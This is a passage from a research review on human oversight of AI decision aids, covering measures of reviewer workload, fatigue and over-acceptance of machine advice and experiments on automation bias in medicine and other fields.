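*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory work that estimated load from a combination of signals with better than 90% accuracy. That is impressive, but at 90% accuracy, an alarm system that takes one reading a minute would still be wrong about 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Averaging over several minutes would remove some of these errors but delay the alarm.

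Grzeszczuk and colleagues, one of whom has worked as a controller at Poland's busiest airport, say that sensor projects for controllers are still being tested. They acknowledge that staff may fear the data will be used to evaluate them and dismiss some of them. An employer with continuous heart data on every reviewer could use it that way.

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of working time that a person spends on tasks. It can be calculated from the number of cases and the time each one takes, without sensors or questions. Babaei and colleagues list a similar definition of workload, again from Wickens, as the time a task requires divided by the time available. Some control rooms set a limit on utilisation.

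Utilisation can be calculated from the Dallas laboratory's figures. Cytologists using the AI gallery averaged 64.8 seconds per case and 94.7 cases a day, or about 102 minutes of screening, which is 21% of an eight-hour day. With the older system, they averaged 133.2 seconds and 74.5 cases, or 34% of the day. On this measure, the load from screening fell by more than a third while the number of cases rose by 27%. True utilisation was surely higher in both periods, since cytologists have other duties and the timings may not cover every step. Utilisation also counts every minute equally, although a minute with the gallery, where almost every image might matter, could be more tiring than a minute of moving across an ordinary slide.

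It also doesn't show whether alerts arrive close together. Two alerts that take a minute each use only 3% of an hour, but if they arrive at the same time, one has to wait.

The most serious problem for AI oversight is that utilisation is defined by the time a task requires, but computer logs record the time people spend on it. If a reviewer has 480 cases in an eight-hour day and each needs a minute of proper checking, the required time is eight hours and utilisation is 100%. If the reviewer copes by spending ten seconds on each case, the log shows 80 minutes of work and a utilisation of 17%. Rushed checking therefore makes the reviewer appear to have spare time. To avoid this, an employer has to establish the required time separately, for instance by timing careful reviewers who have no queue waiting.

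### Reaction times and sleepiness ratings

The standard test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. A person watches a small display for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a counter starts running, and they press a button as fast as they can to stop it. The device records each reaction time in milliseconds. A rested adult typically takes about a quarter of a second. A response of half a second or more counts as a lapse, and researchers most often report the number of lapses.

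The test is deliberately dull and takes almost no skill, so people hardly improve with practice and an employer can repeat it many times. Sleep loss makes people slower on average, but its clearest effect is to make them erratic. They respond normally for a while and then miss a signal altogether. These lapses are relevant to anyone who has to notice a rare error.

Ten minutes is a long time to take someone away from work, so researchers have also developed a three-minute version, which counts responses of 355 milliseconds or more as lapses. The shorter test gives tired people less time to flag, so it is less likely to detect their fatigue. Neither version has a universally accepted number of lapses that makes someone unfit for duty. The test also measures alertness, not judgement, so a rested reviewer will pass it easily even if they have far too many cases or have stopped disagreeing with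 the AI.

Sleepiness scales take only a few seconds. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate how they have felt over the last few minutes, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting to stay awake). Aviation researchers often use the Samn-Perelli scale, which has seven steps from fully alert to completely exhausted. Airlines can also use models that predict fatigue from work schedules, without testing anyone.

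People are not very good at judging their own fatigue. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. Those in the four- and six-hour groups had more and more lapses on the vigilance test, and by the end they performed as poorly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then more or less levelled off, so they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined. Grzeszczuk and colleagues also warn that mental fatigue can build up without the operator noticing. A high sleepiness rating is a good reason to take someone off a task, but a low rating is weak evidence that they are fit to continue.

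### Workload among health workers who use AI

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The studies covered 2,885 health professionals in seven countries, and 16 used the TLX or a version of it.

Thirteen of the studies tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the pooled results, time pressure, effort, work exhaustion and burnout fell with this software. Mental demand and time spent on notes also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

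These thirteen studies are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Each pooled TLX result combines only two studies, and two products dominate the research. Most participants were volunteers who had adopted the software early, so they were perhaps more likely to enjoy it. In the pooled estimate, the odds of burnout roughly halved, but Gong and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new workplace could range from a 94% reduction in the odds to nearly quadrupling them.

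The studies also used different versions of the questionnaire, which makes their scores hard to compare. Hudson and colleagues had 40 clinicians work with and without a note-drafting tool and found that the composite score was 46.6% lower with the tool (118.2 compared with 221.2). A standard TLX score can't exceed 100, so they evidently added the ratings together instead of averaging them, as NASA's procedure does. The percentage is still meaningful, but neither score can be compared with TLX percentiles.

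Results were mixed for software that interprets images or issues alerts. Wenderott and colleagues found no significant change in TLX scores when radiologists in Germany began using AI to detect prostate cancer on MRI scans, although reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a children's emergency department, Kandaswamy and colleagues found that scores rose from 43 to 57 with an AI system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That increase is larger than the 10 points Gong and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters. In simulations, Sanderson and colleagues found that scores were lower with a tool for managing massive blood transfusions (57.1) than with a paper protocol (64.5). Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging and decision-support tools as very low.

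The two groups may differ because drafting software takes over a chore, and the doctor already knows what the patient said, whereas an alert or a mark on a scan gives the clinician another claim to check, often in the middle of a decision. Most AI decision aids that need human oversight also add claims to check, so the encouraging results for note-drafting tools are a poor guide to them.

None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure excessive trust in the AI or the effort of checking its output. Gong and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether AI reduces mental work or moves it from writing to checking.

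A falling TLX score is ambiguous. A doctor might report less effort because the software wrote a good note that took little time to correct, or because she signed the note without reading it. Her score would probably drop further in the second case. To tell the two apart, a study would have to use the questionnaire and also put known errors into some of the notes and count how many the doctors caught.

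### Estimating workload from a submarine's telemetry

Conklin and colleagues want to avoid questioning operators or attaching sensors to them. Their operator is a submarine fire control technician, who handles weapon planning and tracks nearby vessels. In their concept, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand computers and other nodes. An AI system investigates anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review, faster than anyone can read it.

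The submarine already records its depth, movements and surroundings. The proposal turns these records, or telemetry, into an estimate of how busy the control room is. For example:

- Periscope depth or travel on the surface means high load, and deep water means low load.
- More than 15 tracked contacts, such as other ships, means high load, and 5 to 15 means medium.
- Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour means high load.
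- A torpedo in the water means high load, whatever else is going on.

When the estimate is high, the system handles more of the low-value alerts itself and shows the technician only the most important steps of the AI's reasoning. A separate estimate tracks how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack, which depends on whether its external connections are active. High exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert. The designers leave out the volume of non-cyber alerts and the rate at which displays change, partly because an attacker might manipulate these signals.

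This design has no results yet. Conklin and colleagues describe the rules as candidates that still need calibration against recorded telemetry and reviewers' actual performance. Some of the rules conflict. For example, twenty distant contacts would count as high load because of their number but as low or normal load because of their distance. The central hypothesis, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, is still untested on the submarine.

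The system assumes that capacity is the inverse of load, which looks doubtful even before any calibration. It counts a quiet passage in deep water as a time when the technician can review a lot, but people's attention drifts during long quiet watches. Hart points out that an apparently undemanding vigilance task can impose a very high workload because of boredom. The estimate also applies to the whole room, so it would be the same for a technician who slept for eight hours and one who has been awake for twenty.

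The idea could still be useful on land. A hospital, for example, already knows how many patients are waiting and how many alarms are sounding, and could use these figures to estimate the load on whoever reviews the AI's output. It would first have to calibrate the figures in the same way, by checking whether reviewers miss more errors when they are high.

### Which measures could trigger a limit during a shift?

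To trigger a limit while someone is working, a measure has to produce a result quickly without interfering with the work. It also needs a defensible threshold, which most measures lack.

| Measure | Intrusiveness | Delay | Fitness to trigger a limit during a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Half a minute or more per questionnaire | Usually until the task is over | Poor; better for choosing a caseload in advance |
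| Single-scale rating | A few seconds per prompt | None | Fair, if people answer when they are busy |
| Secondary task | High, because it competes with the work | Seconds to minutes | Poor outside simulators |
| Heart, eye and brain signals | Equipment on or near the body, and loss of privacy | Seconds to minutes | Not ready; too many false alarms |
| Utilisation | None | Minutes | Good for slowing the flow of cases, if the required times are realistic |
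| Telemetry | None | None | Unknown until someone calibrates it |
| Vigilance test | Three to ten minutes away from work | None once the test is over | Good before a shift or during a break, with a local threshold |
| Sleepiness scale | A few seconds | None | Useful for stopping work, not for approving more of it |

An employer choosing measures today could reasonably use utilisation to control how fast cases arrive, along with a short vigilance test at the start of a shift and after a break. Both would need local thresholds. A hospital could set the utilisation threshold by timing careful reviews, and the vigilance threshold by comparing each person's results with their own when rested.

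Attaching consequences to a measure also gives people a reason to influence it. If a high workload rating earns a break, ratings will probably go up, and if it costs a reviewer part of a day's pay, they will go down. Reviewers can also raise their utilisation by leaving a finished case open on the screen. On the vigilance test, fatigue is harder to hide than to fake, and hiding it is the greater safety risk. A rested person who wants a break can press the button slowly on purpose, but an exhausted person who wants to keep working can't stay fast for ten minutes just by trying.

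## How is over-acceptance of machine advice measured, and how large is it?

A rested reviewer with a light caseload can still accept every recommendation, so measures of workload and fatigue won't reveal over-acceptance. The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts, is the easiest figure to get from computer logs, but it is almost useless on its own. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 5 of them are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 5 has an acceptance rate of 95%, but so does one who rejects 5 correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones, making 10 errors.

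Researchers report the figure all the same. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and eight of them gave an acceptance rate. Eight gave a "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. This has the same flaw, since people can switch for the better or for the worse. When the answer is a number, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a third option, the weight of advice:

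Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who estimates a patient's risk at 20%, sees the machine's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.75, because the doctor moved three-quarters of the way to the machine's estimate. This change makes the doctor's estimate more accurate if the true risk is 60% and less accurate if it is 20%.

Asking people how much they rely on a system is also a weak measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

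### One set of 200 slides

Every better measure requires someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Some also require the person's own judgement from before they saw the advice.

Suppose a cytologist reads 200 slides. She judges each one normal or abnormal, then sees the software's label, then gives her final answer. (The Genius system gives no such label.) The software is right on 180 slides. It calls 10 normal slides abnormal and 10 abnormal slides normal.

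| Her first judgement | Software | Her final answer | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 150 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

Her final answer matches the software's on 182 slides, an acceptance rate of 91%. She rejects 6 of its 20 wrong recommendations, an error detection rate of 30%.

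The two kinds of automation error can have separate rates. Suppose she accepted the software's answer on 6 of the 10 normal slides it called abnormal and on 8 of the 10 abnormal slides it called normal. The rates would be 60% and 80%.

Commission error rate = false flags followed / all false flags = 6 / 10 = 60%

Omission error rate = unflagged abnormalities missed / all unflagged abnormalities = 8 / 10 = 80%

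These rates overstate the software's influence, because she would have made some of the same mistakes alone. If her first judgement was already wrong on 3 of the false flags and 5 of the unflagged abnormalities, the software caused only 3 errors of each kind. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The simple rate also counts people who had no such information.

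Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by counting only the cases where the first judgement and the advice disagree. They define two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after correct advice / all wrong first judgements that met correct advice = 18 / 30 = 60%

Relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept against wrong advice / all correct first judgements that met wrong advice = 6 / 12 = 50%

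A perfect reviewer scores 100% on both measures. Someone who always follows the software scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 158 slides where the cytologist and the software agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether she was relying on the software or her own judgment. That makes sense for studying influence, but it omits eight slides where both were wrong, which matter for safety. She could have a perfect self-reliance score and still let all eight errors through. The error detection rate counts these errors, so an employer who wants to know how many get through should use it.

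The two ratios also require a judgement made before seeing the advice, which many workplaces never collect. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. A cytologist using the AI gallery has no unaided opinion to record, and to form one she would have to search the whole slide, which is the work the gallery is meant to save. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it more stubbornly than people who see the advice first.

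### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

A reviewer can have a low error detection rate because she can't tell good advice from bad, or because she can but rarely objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar research in the 1950s, separates the two. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation and the response is an objection. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, 6 / 20 = 0.30. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects, 12 / 180 = 0.067. The two measures are:

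Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.52 − (−1.50) = 0.98

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (−0.52 − 1.50) = 1.01

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. A d′ of 0 means she objects to right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means she tells them apart better. A positive c means she is reluctant to object. The formulas don't work for the two reviewers at the start, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adding half a case to each count.

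Suppose her manager tells her to object more often, but her ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) stays the same. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, she could catch 10 of the 20 errors, but she would also reject about 30 correct recommendations. To catch 14 errors, she would have to reject about 59 correct recommendations. An override target alone can change c, her threshold for objecting, but raising d′ takes better information, more time or more skill.

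Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people from an online panel to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations corrected 29.6% of their wrong first judgements after correct advice, and kept 71.9% of their correct ones after wrong advice. They therefore gave way to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, nearly as often as they gave way to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice, but it looks more like a general reluctance to change their judgements. When the words that influenced the classifier were highlighted, participants gave way to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so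 the highlighting may have helped them a little in telling correct advice from wrong.

Other studies of explanations are less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. It found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to correct advice when explanations contained examples than when they pointed to features of the case. But people given the example-based explanations were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation. The same pattern would appear if examples made people less ready to object to any advice, without changing how well they told right advice from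 wrong.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

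| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the 12 images correctly. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for more tests.

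The 60-point gap in the first row may not be entirely due to bad advice. The readers had a suggestion for every image, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 images without one. Some of the gap could come from correct suggestions raising the figures in the first column, and some from the 12 images being harder.

### A fictitious AI for ear infections

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, first collected answers without AI advice. They showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and asked them to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. Participants then went through the same images in a new order, with probability scores that one of the researchers had made up. The scores pointed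 to the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for 3.

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images with correct advice, but fell from 41% to 25% on the 3 images with wrong advice.

With the advice, participants did 58 points better on the images where it was right than on those where it was wrong, about the same gap as among Dratsch and colleagues' less experienced readers. But 26 of those points were there before anyone saw advice, because the three images with wrong advice were harder. Another 16 came from correct advice helping, and the remaining 16 from wrong advice. The mammography gap may not divide up in the same way, but this is a good reason not to treat all of it as harm from wrong advice.

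Hedman and colleagues report their results as ratios, following a method by Federico Cabitza and colleagues. The ratios take some decoding:

- "Automation bias" compares the times people abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice with the times they kept it. The counts are 174 and 148, so the ratio is about 1.2.
- "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" compares the times people stuck to a wrong diagnosis against correct advice with the times they switched. The counts are 746 and 784, so the ratio is about 0.95.
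- "Technological impact" compares the chance of error without the AI and with it. The counts give the reported 1.4 if one divides the odds of an error without it by the odds with it. A value above 1 means that the AI helped overall.

For the invented cytologist, the three ratios are 6 / 6 = 1.0, 12 / 18 = 0.67 and about 1.6.

An automation bias ratio of 1 still indicates bias, because it means that people give way half the time. The most experienced doctors, with 11 or more years of practice, had a ratio of 0.9, which means that they gave up a correct diagnosis about 47% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%, a drop of 20 points, compared with 18 for the medical students. These results contradict Hedman and colleagues' conclusion that wrong suggestions did not mislead the experienced doctors. These doctors were still much more accurate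 than the students after the wrong suggestions, mostly because their initial accuracy was much higher.

In 284 cases, participants changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI agreed with the correct one. That is 9% of the cases where both were right at first, and it suggests that some of this switching happened because people changed their minds on a second look at a difficult photograph, not because of the AI. The 9% may be too high, because the printed counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, not 75%, and the mismatch is in the cases where the AI was right. A control group that looked at the images twice without AI would have shown how much switching to expect.

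### Physicians and faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that used written cases, which leave more to reason about than eardrum photographs. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, had 75 minutes to work through six cases. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group had access to the model's real recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

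Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

The average includes cases where the advice was sound. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, it was about 28 points on each of those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who did consult it was nearer 40 points. However, the comparison group had good advice, so part of the difference is help that the other physicians never received. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped,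 because everyone had taken it.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the effect. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). They may have become better at judging advice, or may just have followed a second machine that was right more often. Distinguishing these explanations would require cases where the traffic light was wrong.

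### Cancers that the machine didn't mark

The experiments so far mostly concern advice that the machine gives. Errors of omission are harder to study because the machine's mistake is failing to flag something. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

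The 32-point loss was measured against an unaided baseline, so it is better evidence of harm than the larger gap in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. But the loss was measured in only ten readers, on a test set with far more AI errors than usual. The readers could also see the whole mammogram. A cytologist who sees only the cells the software selected might do worse.

People may defer to machines no more than they do to other people. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. A second reviewer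 who sees a colleague's answer may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's.

### High error rates and simulated aids

Half of the advice was wrong in the hotel experiment and in the faulty arm of the physician trial, compared with 30% in the mammography test set and 14% in the ear study. Researchers include this many errors because measuring how often people catch rare ones would take too many cases. The invented cytologist caught 6 of 20 wrong labels, a sample so small that her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If the software erred once in 100 slides, she would have to read 2,000 slides to encounter even those 20 errors.

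The overall loss of accuracy is larger when more of the suggestions are wrong. Inexperienced radiologists who rate 79.7% of images correctly with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones will get about 62% right if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but about 79% right if only 1% are. A result such as "accuracy fell by 14 points" therefore depends on the mix of cases in the experiment. The loss per wrong recommendation applies better to other settings, though not perfectly.

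Over-acceptance could be higher at work than in these experiments, because participants who get bad advice in every third case have more reason to grow suspicious than people who haven't seen an error for a month. Long watches and heavy caseloads, which have their own experiments, may matter too. But over-acceptance could also be lower at work, because mistakes there can harm real patients, and a doctor can usually take longer than 30 seconds, examine the child again or ask a colleague. The invented errors may also be more or less plausible than those of real software, which might fail on cases that people also find hard or make absurd mistakes that anyone would notice.

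No simple correction turns a laboratory figure into a workplace one, because the effects go in both directions. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Most other experiments are further from practice. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and 7 only simulated the AI. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language models in medicine have used fixed written cases, where the doctor can't ask the patient anything.

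### Tools in routine use

Figures from real practice are scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that machines have long interpreted. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. A quarter is well below the rates in the ear and mammography experiments. The tasks and machines differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that rates in practice can be lower than those in the laboratory.

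Large trials of deployed tools mostly record what happens to patients. The biggest is MASAI, in which nearly 106,000 Swedish women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that may be due to chance.

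MASAI doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong result from the AI. They may have done so regularly, with the AI's correct findings more than making up for it. That would still be a good result for the women as a group. The trial is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory studies about whether combining radiologists with AI is safe overall, but a hospital can't use it to find out which of its radiologists have stopped checking the AI's results.

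Dependence on AI may also show up when people work without it. In four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI came into routine use and 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because differences in the patients or the season might explain the change.

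### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice, which is easy to overlook because overriding the machine looks diligent. In the ear study, participants whose first diagnosis was wrong kept it despite correct advice about half the time. In the hotel experiment, participants who were wrong at first rejected correct advice about 70% of the time, but half of all the advice was wrong, so ignoring it did not hurt their results on average.

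People can also fail to use good machine advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 US physicians work on difficult written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test these explanations.

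The cytologist got 162 of the 200 slides right at first and 174 after seeing the labels, but the software got 180. Her overrides corrected 6 of its errors and introduced 12 new ones. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Her reliance doesn't meet that standard because the software did better alone.

Counting all errors equally is too harsh on her if some are more serious than others. An override that only sends a slide to the microscope for a second look takes a few minutes, and catching six errors would be well worth twelve unnecessary looks. If her override goes straight into the patient's report, those twelve mistaken overrides are misdiagnoses.

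## Do heavy workload and long watches make people accept more errors?

Limiting a reviewer's caseload or hours makes oversight safer only if people check the machine less well when they are busy or have worked for a long time. Most experiments on over-acceptance can't show whether this happens, because every participant had the same load. To find out, researchers have to vary the load by adding tasks, lengthening the watch or cutting the time for each case.

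### Checking competes with other tasks

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the usual explanation in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Checking a machine takes attention that the operator also needs for other tasks. When there isn't enough for everything, people pay less attention to the machine that has been working well, since that seems the safest place to cut back. They look at its output less often, or look without taking in what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey call this complacency, and found it when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias partly comes from the same lapses of attention.

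If they are right, people should catch far more of a machine's failures when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already tested this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand over four half-hour sessions, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

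After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with roughly four-fifths in the group whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so constant reliability seems to have reduced their attention even when they had little reason to trust the machine. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

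The researchers controlled the reliability, so its effect is causal. The effect of the extra tasks is slightly less certain because it comes from comparing two separate experiments. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because someone with three jobs who rarely looks at a gauge that is nearly always fine may be dividing their attention sensibly. The missed failures are just as dangerous either way, but taking away one of that person's other jobs might help, while telling them to try harder won't help much.

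A cytologist reviewing a gallery of cells has only one task at a time, so an explanation based on competing tasks may not apply to her. The next case in the queue may compete for her attention much as a second gauge would, but the 1993 experiments didn't test that. Later researchers have found automation bias in people with a single task too, and suggest that it also depends on how hard the machine's output is to verify.

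A more recent experiment suggests that seeing a machine fail makes people check its work more carefully, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an AI agent that sometimes produced defective work with no visible sign of a problem. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when they came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* calls the evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result, so asking them how carefully they had checked would not have revealed the problem.

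### The decline during a long watch

Research on long watches began in wartime, when radar operators on British patrol aircraft were missing submarines and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could usefully keep looking. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, so nearly all of the decline came early. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest showed no such decline.

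Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines during a watch. One view, summarised in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), is that watching demands a lot of attention and gradually uses it up. This fits the finding that people decline faster when events come faster, and it explains why they rate such dull tasks as hard work. The other view is that people disengage and their minds wander because the task is monotonous. This fits another of Mackworth's results, that people kept up their performance when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Feedback shouldn't help much if their attention has run out.

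The two views have different implications for a limit. If reviewers run out of attention, they need rest or a slower flow of cases. If they disengage, a slower flow could make the problem worse, and they may need feedback or a change of activity.

As a watch goes on, people learn how rare signals are and want stronger evidence before they respond, which may explain part of the decline. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises, but their discrimination, or ability to tell signals from noise, may stay the same. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may notice something odd about the next one and still let it pass.

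Railways have tried to keep drivers alert with devices such as pedals they must hold down and buttons they must press at intervals. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to operate the device automatically and correctly even when they have lost track of what is happening around them. Software that makes a reviewer click "confirm" on every case could easily have the same weakness.

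Mackworth's half hour probably does not apply to skilled people who make a decision on every case. In 2024, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published an analysis of 360 specialists who had read more than a million women's mammograms in English breast screening. As a session went on, the specialists read faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Although they were not using AI, the result is good evidence against applying a half-hour limit to case-by-case review. The limit may still apply to jobs where someone waits for an automated system to fail.

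### Clinicians who ignore the machine

In the studies so far, heavy workload made people miss the machine's failures. It may also make them dismiss its advice. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The data covered nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, shown by the clinicians' record system.

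The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, a drop from 20% to 14%, for example. It was also 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could not fall much further.

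The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because a yearly total is a poor measure of how busy a clinician was at a given moment. A clinician has 1,800 visits a year whether they see 30 patients a day for 60 days or 10 a day for 180 days. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

They also tested whether clinicians stop noticing a particular reminder as it becomes familiar. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial found a steady decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so familiarity may matter for some alerts.

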